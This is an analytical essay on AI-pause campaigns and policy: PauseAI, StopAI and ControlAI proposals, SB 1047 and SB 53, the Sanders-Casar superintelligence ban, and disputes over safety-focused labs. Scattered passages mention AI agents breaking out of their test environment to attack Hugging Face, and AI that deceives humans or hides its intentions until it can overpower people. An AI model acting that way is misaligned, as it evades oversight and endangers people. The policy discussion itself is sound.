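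People disagree widely about how low the risk must be before AI development could resume. In *What is the risk level below which you'd be OK with unpausing*, one person thought a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction for each new GPT model would be acceptable. Another found this "wild", because in a population of 8 billion it means 800,000 expected deaths. By Bostrom's count, that many people die of other causes in less than five days. Elmore would stop calling for a pause if researchers solved safety. She told The Inside View that if they had made no progress after 50 years, it would be clearer that people should not build the technology.

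The other argument is about consent. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* says that decisions that bind everyone "must be made with everyone in the room". On this view, a few companies should not gamble with everyone's lives, whether the risk is 1 percent or 50. That is a reason to let the public decide, and the public might decide to go ahead. A ban also binds people who never agreed to it, including a dying patient who would gladly accept the risk. A pause at least leaves the decision open for most people, because a later government can end it, while extinction is permanent.

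### A ban or a weaker law

Campaigners with limited time and money also have to choose what to ask for. They can compare two policies by multiplying each one's chance of adoption by the share of the risk it would remove. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Policy | Chance of adoption | Share of risk removed | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak law | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Ban | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 |
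| Weak law, if alignment is very hard | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.005 |

The weak law is slightly better than the ban, although the ban would remove nine times as much of the risk. But if alignment is so hard that the law removes only 1 percent of the risk, the ban is nine times better.

Each policy lowers the chance of extinction by its product times p. At p = 10 percent, the law in the first row lowers it by 0.5 percentage points and the ban by 0.45. At p = 90 percent, the figures are 4.5 and 4.05. Because p multiplies both products, which policy lowers the chance more depends on how much the weaker law would help, not on p.

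Two people who both put p(doom) at 90 percent can want different policies. One may think that alignment is solvable but the companies are careless, in which case compulsory testing could remove much of the danger. The other may think that nobody has any idea how to align a superintelligence, so testing would achieve almost nothing. The second person should prefer a ban, and so should someone who shares that view of alignment but has a p(doom) of only 10 percent because they doubt anyone will build superintelligence soon. The belief that superintelligence would almost certainly cause doom if built matters to this choice mainly because people who hold it usually expect weaker measures to fail.

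The comparison treats the choice between the two policies as a one-time decision. But a weak law might lead to a stronger one, or it might convince legislators that they have dealt with the problem. The comparison also assumes that campaigning for one policy doesn't affect the other's chances. Elmore thinks calling for a pause makes smaller measures look moderate and so helps them pass. Bostrom worries that such calls could instead unite AI companies against safety advocates, or produce bad regulation that adds costs without reducing the danger.

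Finally, p cancels only if the two options cost about the same. If alignment is very hard, the ban's advantage is 0.04 × p × V. If the ban's expected cost exceeded the law's by 0.4 percent of V (also an invented figure), the ban would be the better choice only for someone whose p was above 10 percent.

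## What exactly do they want stopped, and for how long?

PauseAI wants an international halt to training powerful general AI until people can make it safe and keep it under democratic control, which may never happen. StopAI wants a permanent ban on AGI, with limits strict enough to rule out almost every modern neural network. ControlAI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but its most detailed plan is meant to prevent its development for 20 years while scientists learn to control advanced AI.

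The table compares the treaty proposal in PauseAI (2025), the demands to governments in StopAI's proposal, and *A Narrow Path* (2024), which Andrea Miotti of ControlAI wrote with Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport. "Operations" means the total number of calculations used to train a model.

| | PauseAI | StopAI | *A Narrow Path* |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is prohibited | Training powerful general AI without a guarantee of safety | Creating or keeping general-purpose AI | Building superintelligence, and some methods that could lead to it |
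| Trigger | Over 10¹² parameters, over 10²⁵ operations, or an expected score over 86% on an exam called MMLU | Abilities equal to GPT-4's; over 10²⁵ operations, later 10¹² | Dangerous abilities and methods, plus limits on computing power |
| Verification | Chip tracking, inspections, energy and financial monitoring, whistleblowers | Tracking hardware like nuclear supplies | Licences and monitoring of large computing facilities |
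| Enforcer | International agency modelled on the nuclear watchdog, the IAEA | New US agency | National regulators, then an international commission |
| What ends it | Guaranteed safety and democratic control | Nothing | No fixed date |

### PauseAI's pause

PauseAI (2024), an earlier version of the proposal, called for a halt to training anything "more powerful than GPT-4". The later version calls the pause "temporary" and bases the threshold on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, instead of on GPT-4. GPT-4 had scored about 86 percent on MMLU, so the threshold hardly changed.

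That limit is well below what today's best models can do, since GPT-4 came out in 2023. PauseAI doesn't ask anyone to delete existing models, but a company that couldn't guarantee safety couldn't train a new model as capable as GPT-4. Narrow systems, such as those that help diagnose cancer from images, would be exempt.

*Mitigating pause failures* proposes banning only "the largest, general models". But training runs above a much lower size would also need the international agency's approval. PauseAI suggests setting that threshold at 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion, so many small developers would need permission too.

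PauseAI doesn't define a guarantee of safety, but it says that alignment may be unsolvable, in which case "we should never allow training of such systems." It also isn't clear who would have to be in charge to meet PauseAI's other condition, democratic control. In *Pause World*, Elmore suggests that the United Nations could oversee the treaty, and thinks that even a treaty between only the United States and China would represent more of humanity than the present race does.

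In 2024 PauseAI wanted every UN member to sign a treaty at a summit. By February 2025 it had concluded that the summits weren't producing anything binding. It asked instead for a faster process that no single country could veto but that had "buy-in from all countries". The last two aims conflict, because a country without a veto can still refuse to sign.

The proposal also covers a time when people might be able to train a superintelligence for a few thousand dollars. For that situation, PauseAI suggests limiting progress in computer chips and restricting the publication of better training algorithms, with methods like those governments use against illegal pornography. These measures make sense only if the pause might last for decades, and they bring it closer to the intrusive enforcement that Belrose feared.

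### How much AI would StopAI ban?

On whether it wants to ban all AI, StopAI says, "Not necessarily, just whatever is necessary to keep humanity alive." Its headline demand covers only AGI, but its detailed demands go much further.

StopAI wants governments to first destroy every neural network trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, roughly the amount used for GPT-4. Because better algorithms let developers do more with less computing, it then wants to limit training to 10¹² operations, ten trillion times lower. A network with 100,000 parameters that learns to read handwritten digits from 60,000 images in ten passes needs about 3.6 × 10¹¹ operations, so it would still be legal. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, used several hundred thousand times the limit.

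StopAI may not have meant this. It compares its limit with IBM's Watson computer, which it rates at 80 teraFLOPS. That figure is a speed, in operations per second, while a limit on training counts total operations. StopAI did expect serious disruption, though. It considers phasing out larger systems slowly to prevent "infrastructure collapse", but favors doing it swiftly because it considers collapse preferable to extinction.

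It also wants to ban all AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and to let members of a profession vote to keep AI tools out of their work. Taken literally, the proposal would ban most of modern AI. These demands are about deepfakes, copyright and jobs, and would make sense even if AI could never kill everyone.

In January 2026, after its founders had left, StopAI described its aim on social media as a "permanent global ban on the development of artificial super intelligence". This is narrower than the limits it sought before, but a one-line description isn't enough to show that the group has dropped them.

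The proposal would require the new US agency to be staffed by experts who don't benefit from AI's development. "Most importantly", they would have to believe that nobody can ever solve the problem of controlling an AGI. An agency staffed this way could hardly conclude that an AGI was safe, whatever the evidence.

StopAI's proposal doesn't include a treaty. The group plans to halt AI in the United States first and then, if the Chinese and Russian governments won't listen to their people, help those people resist peacefully. This plan is weak given StopAI's belief that an AGI built anywhere would kill everyone.

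### ControlAI's 20 years

*A Narrow Path* has three phases. In the first, countries pass laws and set up regulators to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, they create an international system strong enough to survive rivalry between states. In the third, scientists learn how to measure intelligence and design powerful AI that stays under human control. The first-phase measures should hold for 20 years, but superintelligence would not become legal when that period ended.

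The first phase restricts methods and abilities as well as size. Miotti and his co-authors would prohibit AI systems that improve other AI systems, systems that can break out of their computing environment, and systems whose limits developers can't predict in advance. The ban on systems that can break out would apply to some that already exist, because OpenAI's agents broke out when they attacked Hugging Face. Regulators would also use computing power as a rough measure of general intelligence and tighten the limits on it as algorithms improved.

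In the second phase, an International AI Safety Commission would oversee the limits worldwide, and a joint laboratory called GUARD would do advanced research on behalf of the countries that signed. Miotti already held similar views in 2023, when he and Akash Wasil drafted *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, based partly on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. They cited MAGIC, a plan Miotti had also co-written, which would have restricted "godlike AI" until experts and policymakers were confident that people could develop it safely. MAGIC would have put the most advanced AI development in a single international organisation. PauseAI says this is not its proposal because a single organisation, though easier to control, would also be a single point of failure.

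### Does a pause assume that alignment is solvable?

Whether a group thinks alignment is solvable only partly predicts whether it asks for a pause or a permanent ban. StopAI wants a permanent ban, and it wants to make the belief that control is impossible a job requirement. PauseAI asks for a pause, but its proposal allows for one that never ends. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes make the same allowance when they say that nobody should build superintelligence "until or unless" people know how to keep it safe. They call the pause an instrument and would support something else if it prevented catastrophe better.

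ControlAI doesn't fit either. It campaigns for a prohibition, but the third phase of its plan makes sense only if people can eventually control very powerful AI. This is consistent with the group's origins in Conjecture.

The conditions for lifting the prohibition are a better guide to what each group wants than the words "pause" and "ban". Those conditions depend mostly on what each group expects from future research.

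### A prohibition with an "until"

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the signatories included Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon. Although the statement calls for a "prohibition" rather than a pause, its two conditions for lifting it are much like PauseAI's conditions of safety and democratic control.

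The Future of Life Institute also released a poll, described in its *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*. 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the current lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone outside the 5 percent, but that group could include people with no opinion and people who want faster development with some rules, so the 64 percent is a better measure of support for the statement.

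### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day, according to The Standard.

Sanders and Casar narrowed their definition of superintelligence in those three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* at first covered any AI that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. This would have banned AGI as well, and perhaps OpenAI's Astra, which came out the same day. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president said Astra could be powerful enough to count as AGI. By 23 September, an AI had to exceed human performance across most domains to meet the definition, according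 to their press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

An AI also counts as superintelligence if it could destroy or disempower humanity. Regulators could not safely test for that directly, so the bill's additional ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics" matters. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans, and to modify its own functions. Depending on how officials interpret "deceive humans", the ban could cover many current models.

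The bill's temporary pause applies to advanced AI, which the House version generally defines as a system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold every year. A fixed threshold would soon miss dangerous systems if better algorithms kept reducing the computing needed for a given ability. For example, if that amount halved each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today would take about 10²² in ten years.

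During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that wasn't already released. Unless the bill makes an exception, a company also couldn't retrain a released model to fix a safety flaw.

Under the bill, the pause would end once the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules. That could take only months if officials quickly wrote weak rules, or years if a president never filled the department's posts. After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing advanced AI and get approval before releasing it. PauseAI wants a guarantee of safety before training starts again, which is much stricter than the bill's condition.

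Individuals who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a 10-year ban from the industry. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution. The ban on superintelligence itself would be permanent unless Congress repealed it.

Supporters of this permanent ban don't necessarily believe in near-certain doom. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill in the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) because superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong". Food & Water Watch's petition for the bill, *Congress: Sponsor the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, cites a greater than 10 percent chance of extinction. The Alliance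 for Secure AI, an advocacy group that also worries about superintelligence, praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

There is no clear evidence that PauseAI, StopAI or ControlAI helped to draft the bill or formally endorsed it. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, credits none of them, and neither does the later press release. ControlAI is the most likely to have had some influence, since it briefs American lawmakers and has drafted a bill for Britain. The shared threshold of 10²⁵ operations doesn't prove a connection, because the European Union's AI Act uses the same number.

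Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported that the sponsors wanted the bill to be a top priority if Democrats won Congress in November. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reported that Democrats won both chambers and that Representative Yassamin Ansari then called for a pause and a ban "on day 1". Both versions of the bill were still in committee after the election. They will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. President Trump, who told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", could also veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber.

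## How do they treat incremental laws such as SB 1047?

PauseAI US wants frontier AI development to stop, but in 2024 it campaigned for SB 1047, a California bill that would have let development continue under safety rules. There is no clear record of what StopAI, ControlAI or PauseAI Global thought of the bill. That makes it impossible to show that the groups most certain of doom were the least willing to accept partial measures, and PauseAI US's support for the bill is slight evidence against it.

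### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047. One of its three co-sponsors was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence statement on extinction in 2023. The bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of over $100 million. Encode Justice, a youth group that also co-sponsored the bill, said no public model was that large yet.

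The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes the June version of the bill. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it from theft, make sure it could shut the model down completely, and write a safety protocol. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm" and take reasonable steps to prevent one. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes that an AI committed on its own. The developer couldn't release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. The bill would also have required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, and companies renting out large computing clusters to ask customers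 whether they meant to train a covered model.

The committee's staff opened their analysis with a warning from current and former AI company employees that losing control of AI could end in human extinction. But they stressed that the bill didn't ban AI above any size or require a licence to build it, and they called its requirements "not onerous", partly because developers already claimed to do much the same. That gave developers good reason to worry less about the bill, but someone who expected their existing methods to kill everyone could take it as a reason to doubt that the bill would change much.

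Legislators weakened the bill in August. They removed criminal penalties for lying to the government, dropped a planned regulatory division, and asked developers to take "reasonable care" over safety instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. They also limited the attorney general's power to seek fines before a model had caused harm or posed an imminent threat. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic had been heavily involved in the changes that protected companies from punishment unless their models harmed the public.

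For anyone worried about extinction, the most important of these changes is the limit on fining companies before harm occurs. A fine after a cyberattack can make a company more careful, but no one could impose a fine after extinction. The weakened bill could still have helped if precautions against smaller disasters also made extinction less likely. The attorney general could also have acted on an imminent threat, though an AI that behaved well until it could overpower people might not have looked like one.

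### Newsom's veto

The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. He mainly objected that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions.

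His first objection has some merit. If computing halved in price every two and a half years, a training run that cost $100 million in 2024 would cost $25 million in 2029. The law would no longer cover it, although the resulting model would be no safer. His second objection makes sense for an AI that approves loans or reads X-rays, but it applies poorly to the risk of extinction. The agents that later attacked Hugging Face were in a test, and nobody had given them a high-risk job. SB 1047's duties began before training, so they would at least have applied at the right time.

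The blogger thezvi replied line by line to Newsom's veto message and pointed out that Newsom had called for mandatory safety protocols in the same message. The blogger wrote that the main effect of SB 1047 would have been to make anyone spending $100 million on a model create, publish and follow such a protocol.

### What the groups did

Holly Elmore and her colleague Felix De Simone asked supporters of PauseAI US to lobby for SB 1047 on 12 August 2024, three days before a committee hearing that could have stopped it. Their post, *Californians, tell your reps to vote yes on SB 1047!* (Elmore and De Simone, 2024), called it a "landmark bill" that would decrease existential risk and might inspire other states to follow. They worried that lobbying by technology companies would get it "watered down". The post doesn't mention a pause, which the bill would not have imposed.

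The August amendments were the kind of change they had feared. Elmore was still helping a reader find the campaign's email templates on 20 August, after the amendments, so she had probably not given up on the bill. But sharing a link doesn't show that she endorsed the changes.

Holly Elmore gave up nothing by supporting SB 1047. In *Holly Elmore*, a short profile by the Future of Life Institute, she describes her group's goal as an international treaty to pause frontier AI, which no American state could sign. She also thinks calls for a pause help smaller measures pass by making them look moderate.

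StopAI, ControlAI and PauseAI are missing from the lists of SB 1047's supporters and opponents that legislative staff compiled in April and June 2024. Their absence is weak evidence of their positions, because the lists also omit PauseAI US, which campaigned for the bill in August. StopAI may not have existed for most of the months when legislators were considering the bill. When it did set out its demands, it asked for a permanent ban, and it blockaded OpenAI in October, after the veto.

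Andrea Miotti and his co-authors proposed in ControlAI's plan, *A Narrow Path*, that regulators license large computing facilities and limit how much computing developers could use. SB 1047 did neither, so it fell well short of what they thought necessary. They might still have favored the bill, since PauseAI US campaigned for it despite also wanting far more than it offered.

### A first step or false reassurance?

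In a statement printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, Wiener said the bill wouldn't address all of AI's risks but was "a necessary step forward". A first law creates habits and institutions that a later one can build on. SB 1047 would have made developers measure their training runs, report incidents and build the means to shut a model down. A government that wanted to enforce a pause would need most of these. This argument depends on somebody passing a second law, and a state could easily stop after the first.

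Some supporters said openly that the bill asked for little. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known AI researchers, called it "remarkably light-touch" given the size of the risks, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Condemns Governor Newsom’s Veto of Critical AI Regulation Bill* (2024). The Future of Life Institute backed the bill in the spring but told legislators that technology companies "should not be grading their own homework", and asked for independent audits. In June the Assembly committee added compulsory audits from 2028. The institute may not deserve all the credit, since Senate staff had also suggested audits, but its criticism clearly didn't cause the bill to fail. Criticizing a bill while supporting it is still risky, because opponents can quote the complaints. Newsom, who did not support the bill, complained about false security.

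None of the three groups seems to have publicly opposed SB 1047 as too weak, but someone who shares their beliefs could. A law that requires "reasonable care" in building a superintelligence implies that careful people can build one safely, and StopAI's members think nobody can. They would consider any safety certificate for AGI false, even if the auditor was honest, and a company could show it to the public and investors. Legislators who had spent a year on the bill might also feel that they had dealt with AI and move on.

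Rob Eleveld, whose Transparency Coalition campaigns about AI training data rather than extinction, made a related complaint while SB 1047 was pending, saying that the technology lobby had failed to defeat the bill but had weakened it so much that it might have no real effect on safety. A weak law can be better for a company than no law, because it is harder to campaign against an industry that the state already regulates.

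False reassurance matters less the more a weak law reduces the risk. In the earlier invented example, a ban would remove 90 percent of the risk but has only a 5 percent chance of passing, so it removes 4.5 percent on average. A weak law that removed 10 percent would be worth having even if it ended all hope of a ban. A weak law that removed only 1 percent would do more harm than good if it cut the ban's chances from 5 percent to below about 3.9 percent. Someone who thinks ordinary precautions are nearly useless against superintelligence should therefore judge a weak law mostly by its effect on later laws. They could still support it if they thought it would make a ban more likely.

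The public can also feel falsely reassured when there is no law. After the veto, Senator Wiener's office published his reply that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". In 2023, AI companies had promised the White House that they would test their models before release, and such promises can reassure people at least as much as a weak law can. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, thought the companies' lobbying showed how much they disliked even the bill's limits. In *Statement on the veto of California bill SB 1047* (2024), he wrote that they wanted to "be accountable to no one". Their strong opposition suggests that the bill would have had some effect, although companies also fight laws that cost them money and protect nobody.

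### The laws that came next

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts to advise on regulating frontier AI. Wiener drew on their work for SB 53, which the state senate approved 37 to 0, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The bill mostly requires large developers to be open about their safety practices. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called it the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047, but also said California would become the first state to regulate catastrophic risk from AI. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025.

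The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, found that the three most significant state bills on frontier AI that year all focused on transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047. New York's RAISE Act, which also regulates frontier developers, is due to take effect in January 2027.

This history partly supports both sides. The failure of SB 1047 led to a weaker bill, SB 53, which fits Bostrom's worry that demanding too much can cause a backlash. But SB 53 might never have existed if Wiener hadn't tried SB 1047 first. SB 53 also didn't stop politicians from wanting more, since Sanders and Casar announced their plan to ban superintelligence less than a year after Newsom signed it. That is only weak evidence against the fear of false reassurance, because the attack on Hugging Face had alarmed legislators by then, and a California transparency law could hardly have kept them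 calm.

The campaign groups' positions on SB 53 and the RAISE Act are harder to establish, but PauseAI US clearly opposed a 2025 plan in Congress to stop states from enforcing such laws. In May, a House committee put a ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation into a large budget bill. Elmore and De Simone (2025), in *[urgent] Americans*, asked people to call their senators. They wrote that stopping the states "might be okay" if Congress could be trusted to regulate AI meaningfully, but that it could not. The Senate rejected the plan 99 to 1 that summer.

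The advocacy group ARI (2025) warned that the House and Senate versions of the plan would curb comprehensive laws on frontier AI, and gave SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as examples. The plan would presumably have obstructed a state ban on superintelligence too, so even someone who cared only about a ban had a reason to oppose it. StopAI protested outside OpenAI's offices that May, while Congress was considering the plan. Kirchner told Campbell that the group's "primary demand" was a permanent ban on AGI and superintelligence. That wording allows for lesser demands, but Campbell doesn't quote him on the states' powers.

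Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the Frontier Act in July 2026. It is a harder test than SB 53 because it goes further. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, the act would require audits of AI developers, with duties that depend on a company's revenue and resources. A new official in the Commerce Department could license independent organisations to assess the companies. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

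This last power is the closest the bill comes to a pause, and PauseAI could see it as a useful start. But it reverses the burden of proof Elmore wants, because companies could continue until an official saw a catastrophe coming. If Yudkowsky is right that a dangerous AI would hide its intentions until it could win, the official might not notice the danger in time. There is no clear record of any of the three groups supporting or opposing the bill.

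The usual argument for a partial law is that it can pass. SB 53 became law, but SB 1047, also a partial law, failed. In September 2026, the Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* described dozens of lawmakers promoting AI proposals but little sign that Congress would pass any. If a modest federal law is also unlikely to pass, campaigners lose less by asking for a ban.

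### Did certainty make them less willing?

Elmore campaigned for SB 1047 after calling for an indefinite global pause for about a year, so wanting much more didn't stop her from supporting a partial law. Her support is weaker evidence that people who believe doom is nearly certain will back such laws, because she may have been less certain at the time. Her most pessimistic remarks date from 2026, and her estimate of doom used to be lower.

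Hinton, who put the risk at 10 to 20 percent, supported the same bill. He and Elmore could both think some binding rules were better than none, even if they disagreed about the size of the risk.

StopAI best fits the expected pattern. It put the chance of extinction above 99 percent, and its main demands include no partial law. But it also thinks safety is impossible to prove, which is a more direct reason to ignore safety rules than its extinction estimate. Tactics may also matter. PauseAI US organises people to contact their representatives, and a bill with a hearing date gives them something specific to ask for, whereas StopAI's founders wanted to block doors and didn't need a bill for that.

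ControlAI doesn't fit the pattern. It speaks publicly only of a "risk" of extinction, yet Miotti has rejected merely slowing down as a response to that risk. A group's view of a partial law depends on how much safety it expects the law to provide, so it can sound moderate about the probability of extinction and still be uncompromising about the remedy.

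## Why do they treat safety-focused labs as part of the danger?

The campaigners think no company knows how to make superintelligence safe, so even a careful company could kill everyone by building it. They also accuse such companies of speeding up the race and making it look more responsible than it is. In 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed that AI development should slow down. That addressed part of the complaint, but Anthropic's chief executive still rejected a pause, and ControlAI still wanted a ban.

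### The labs' case

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains why he and other former OpenAI executives started Anthropic. He thinks the chance of an AI disaster is not fixed, but depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. Several companies can build powerful AI, so he wanted one of them to do it well and get the others to copy it, a strategy he calls the "Race to the Top".

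It works largely through hiring. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

Amodei admits that although a leading company has more influence on the others, being ahead "also accelerates the field". He still thinks Anthropic's record justifies this strategy, and says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

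### The case against it

The campaigners' first objection is that care makes little difference if nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careless company that wins the race has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, a careful winner has a 10 percent chance, and a careful company that joins has a one in three chance of winning. Joining cuts the overall risk from 20 percent to about 16.7 percent, which is worthwhile unless the extra competition makes everyone hurry enough to add more than 3.3 percentage points. If the two chances are 99 and 98 percent instead, joining cuts the risk by only a third of a point, and almost any extra haste would cancel the benefit.

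The first objection therefore comes naturally to someone who thinks doom is nearly certain, because on that view a careful company could do little to lower the risk. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 20 percent could make the same objection only if they thought the careful company would be nearly as dangerous as the careless one.

The argument about China also depends on how likely doom is. Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build AI first. If superintelligence would almost surely kill everyone, it hardly matters who builds it, but at a moderate risk it matters a lot, because the most likely result is a superintelligence that doesn't kill everyone, and people would then have to live with whoever owns it.

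The objection that an extra competitor speeds up the race holds at any level of risk, and Amodei partly accepts it. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic encourages its rivals both to race to superintelligence and to be responsible. Amodei says in a footnote that a company in second place can still improve the others, though less powerfully. If so, he needs to show that the extra influence from being first is worth the extra speed, and his hiring story doesn't settle that.

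The campaigners' third objection concerns the labs' reputation for safety. Elmore theorizes that AI companies first talked about extinction to attract staff who cared about it, which fits Amodei's account of recruitment quite well. Both think a reputation for safety attracts talented people, but Amodei thinks this makes the industry safer, while Elmore thinks it helps a dangerous company grow.

ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, published in June 2026, applies a similar argument to politicians. ControlAI accuses Anthropic and OpenAI of sounding worried to one audience and optimistic to another while they keep building AI. It compares them with the oil and tobacco industries, and says that looking concerned and promising to carry on "responsibly" is more effective lobbying than denying that a product is harmful.

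Someone who puts the risk of AI doom at only 5 percent can accept this argument, because it is about how politicians react. But it is hard to test, because a sincerely worried company and one pretending to be worried might publish the same essay. ControlAI also overstates its evidence. It says that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, avoided the subject of losing control when CNN's Anderson Cooper asked him about the dangers of self-improving AI. Clark talked mostly about trust and verification, but he finished by asking how people could keep control of fleets of AI scientists much larger and faster than any before.

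### The hunger strikes

On 1 September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes. He had left StopAI the month before, so this wasn't a StopAI action.

Reichstadter gave a security guard a letter asking Amodei for a meeting. According to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025), he demanded that Anthropic stop endangering lives by developing AI and use its resources to help end the global race through international negotiations. He also demanded that Amodei explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives, and pointed out that Amodei himself acknowledges the risk.

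The hunger strike took place outside Anthropic, the company with the best reputation for safety. One supporter argued at the time that more of Anthropic's staff cared about the danger, so a hunger striker at the door would cause more debate inside. Amodei had also spoken about the risk more than most executives and would look inconsistent if he ignored the strike. StopAI had already been in legal trouble for its blockades at OpenAI, where guards might have removed a protester sooner.

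Michaël Trazzi began a parallel strike outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters a few days later, and Denys Sheremet came from Amsterdam to join him. Trazzi asked Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if every other major AI company agreed to do the same. Trazzi gave up after about a week, when he had fainted and two doctors had advised him to stop, but Sheremet carried on.

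Trazzi's demand was cleverer than Reichstadter's first one, which was that Anthropic stop at once, whatever anyone else did. Trazzi wanted a company to promise to stop if its rivals did too. A company that says it must build superintelligence because its rivals will would lose that excuse if they stopped, and it could make the promise without giving up its lead. It could still object that nobody could check whether the others had stopped, or that the promise would be empty without Chinese companies. But someone who put the risk at 5 percent could easily support Trazzi's demand.

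In the second week of his 30-day fast, Reichstadter told Sheremet the story of Sodom, which God agrees to spare if Abraham can find ten righteous people there. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said. According to Morgan, neither company responded, though newspapers and websites covered the strikes.

### DeepMind's promises

PauseAI made a narrower complaint about DeepMind. At an earlier protest at the company, it had demanded a summit to pause AI. In June 2025 it organised another protest to hold DeepMind to account for what PauseAI called "their broken promises". Google and other companies had pledged at a 2024 summit in Seoul to be open about how they assess the risks of their most powerful models, including how outsiders take part in the assessments. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published safety documentation for it only weeks later, which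 PauseAI considered a breach of that pledge.

British parliamentarians later signed a letter calling on Hassabis to honour the commitments. A DeepMind spokesperson told TIME that the company was fulfilling them and that outside testers, including the British government's AI Security Institute, had checked Gemini 2.5. This addressed whether outsiders had tested the model, but the main complaint was that DeepMind had told the public too little and had done so too late.

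People could join this protest without believing that AI would cause extinction, or even wanting a pause, because the protesters were asking a company to do what it had said it would do. The protest also helped PauseAI's larger argument, because when a company publishes a safety report late, people have a reason to doubt that it would keep a much harder promise, such as stopping.

### Should safety researchers work there?

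Many people who share the campaigners' fears work for AI companies or have helped fund them. Morgan notes that the AI safety movement has traditionally tried to influence labs from the inside. Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder associated with effective altruism, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which is now PauseAI Global's largest single funder.

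Elmore discussed this in a 2026 episode of Doom Debates whose title calls people who join OpenAI and Anthropic "enablers". The word fits her view that worried researchers who join a company also make its concern about AI risk look sincere.

*The Compendium*, which Leahy co-wrote, is harsher about the founders. It blames the race mainly on people who expect AGI to create a utopia and want to build it themselves, and it lists Anthropic among the companies driving the race. Leahy understands the appeal of the labs' strategy because his own company, Conjecture, set out to build controllable AI.

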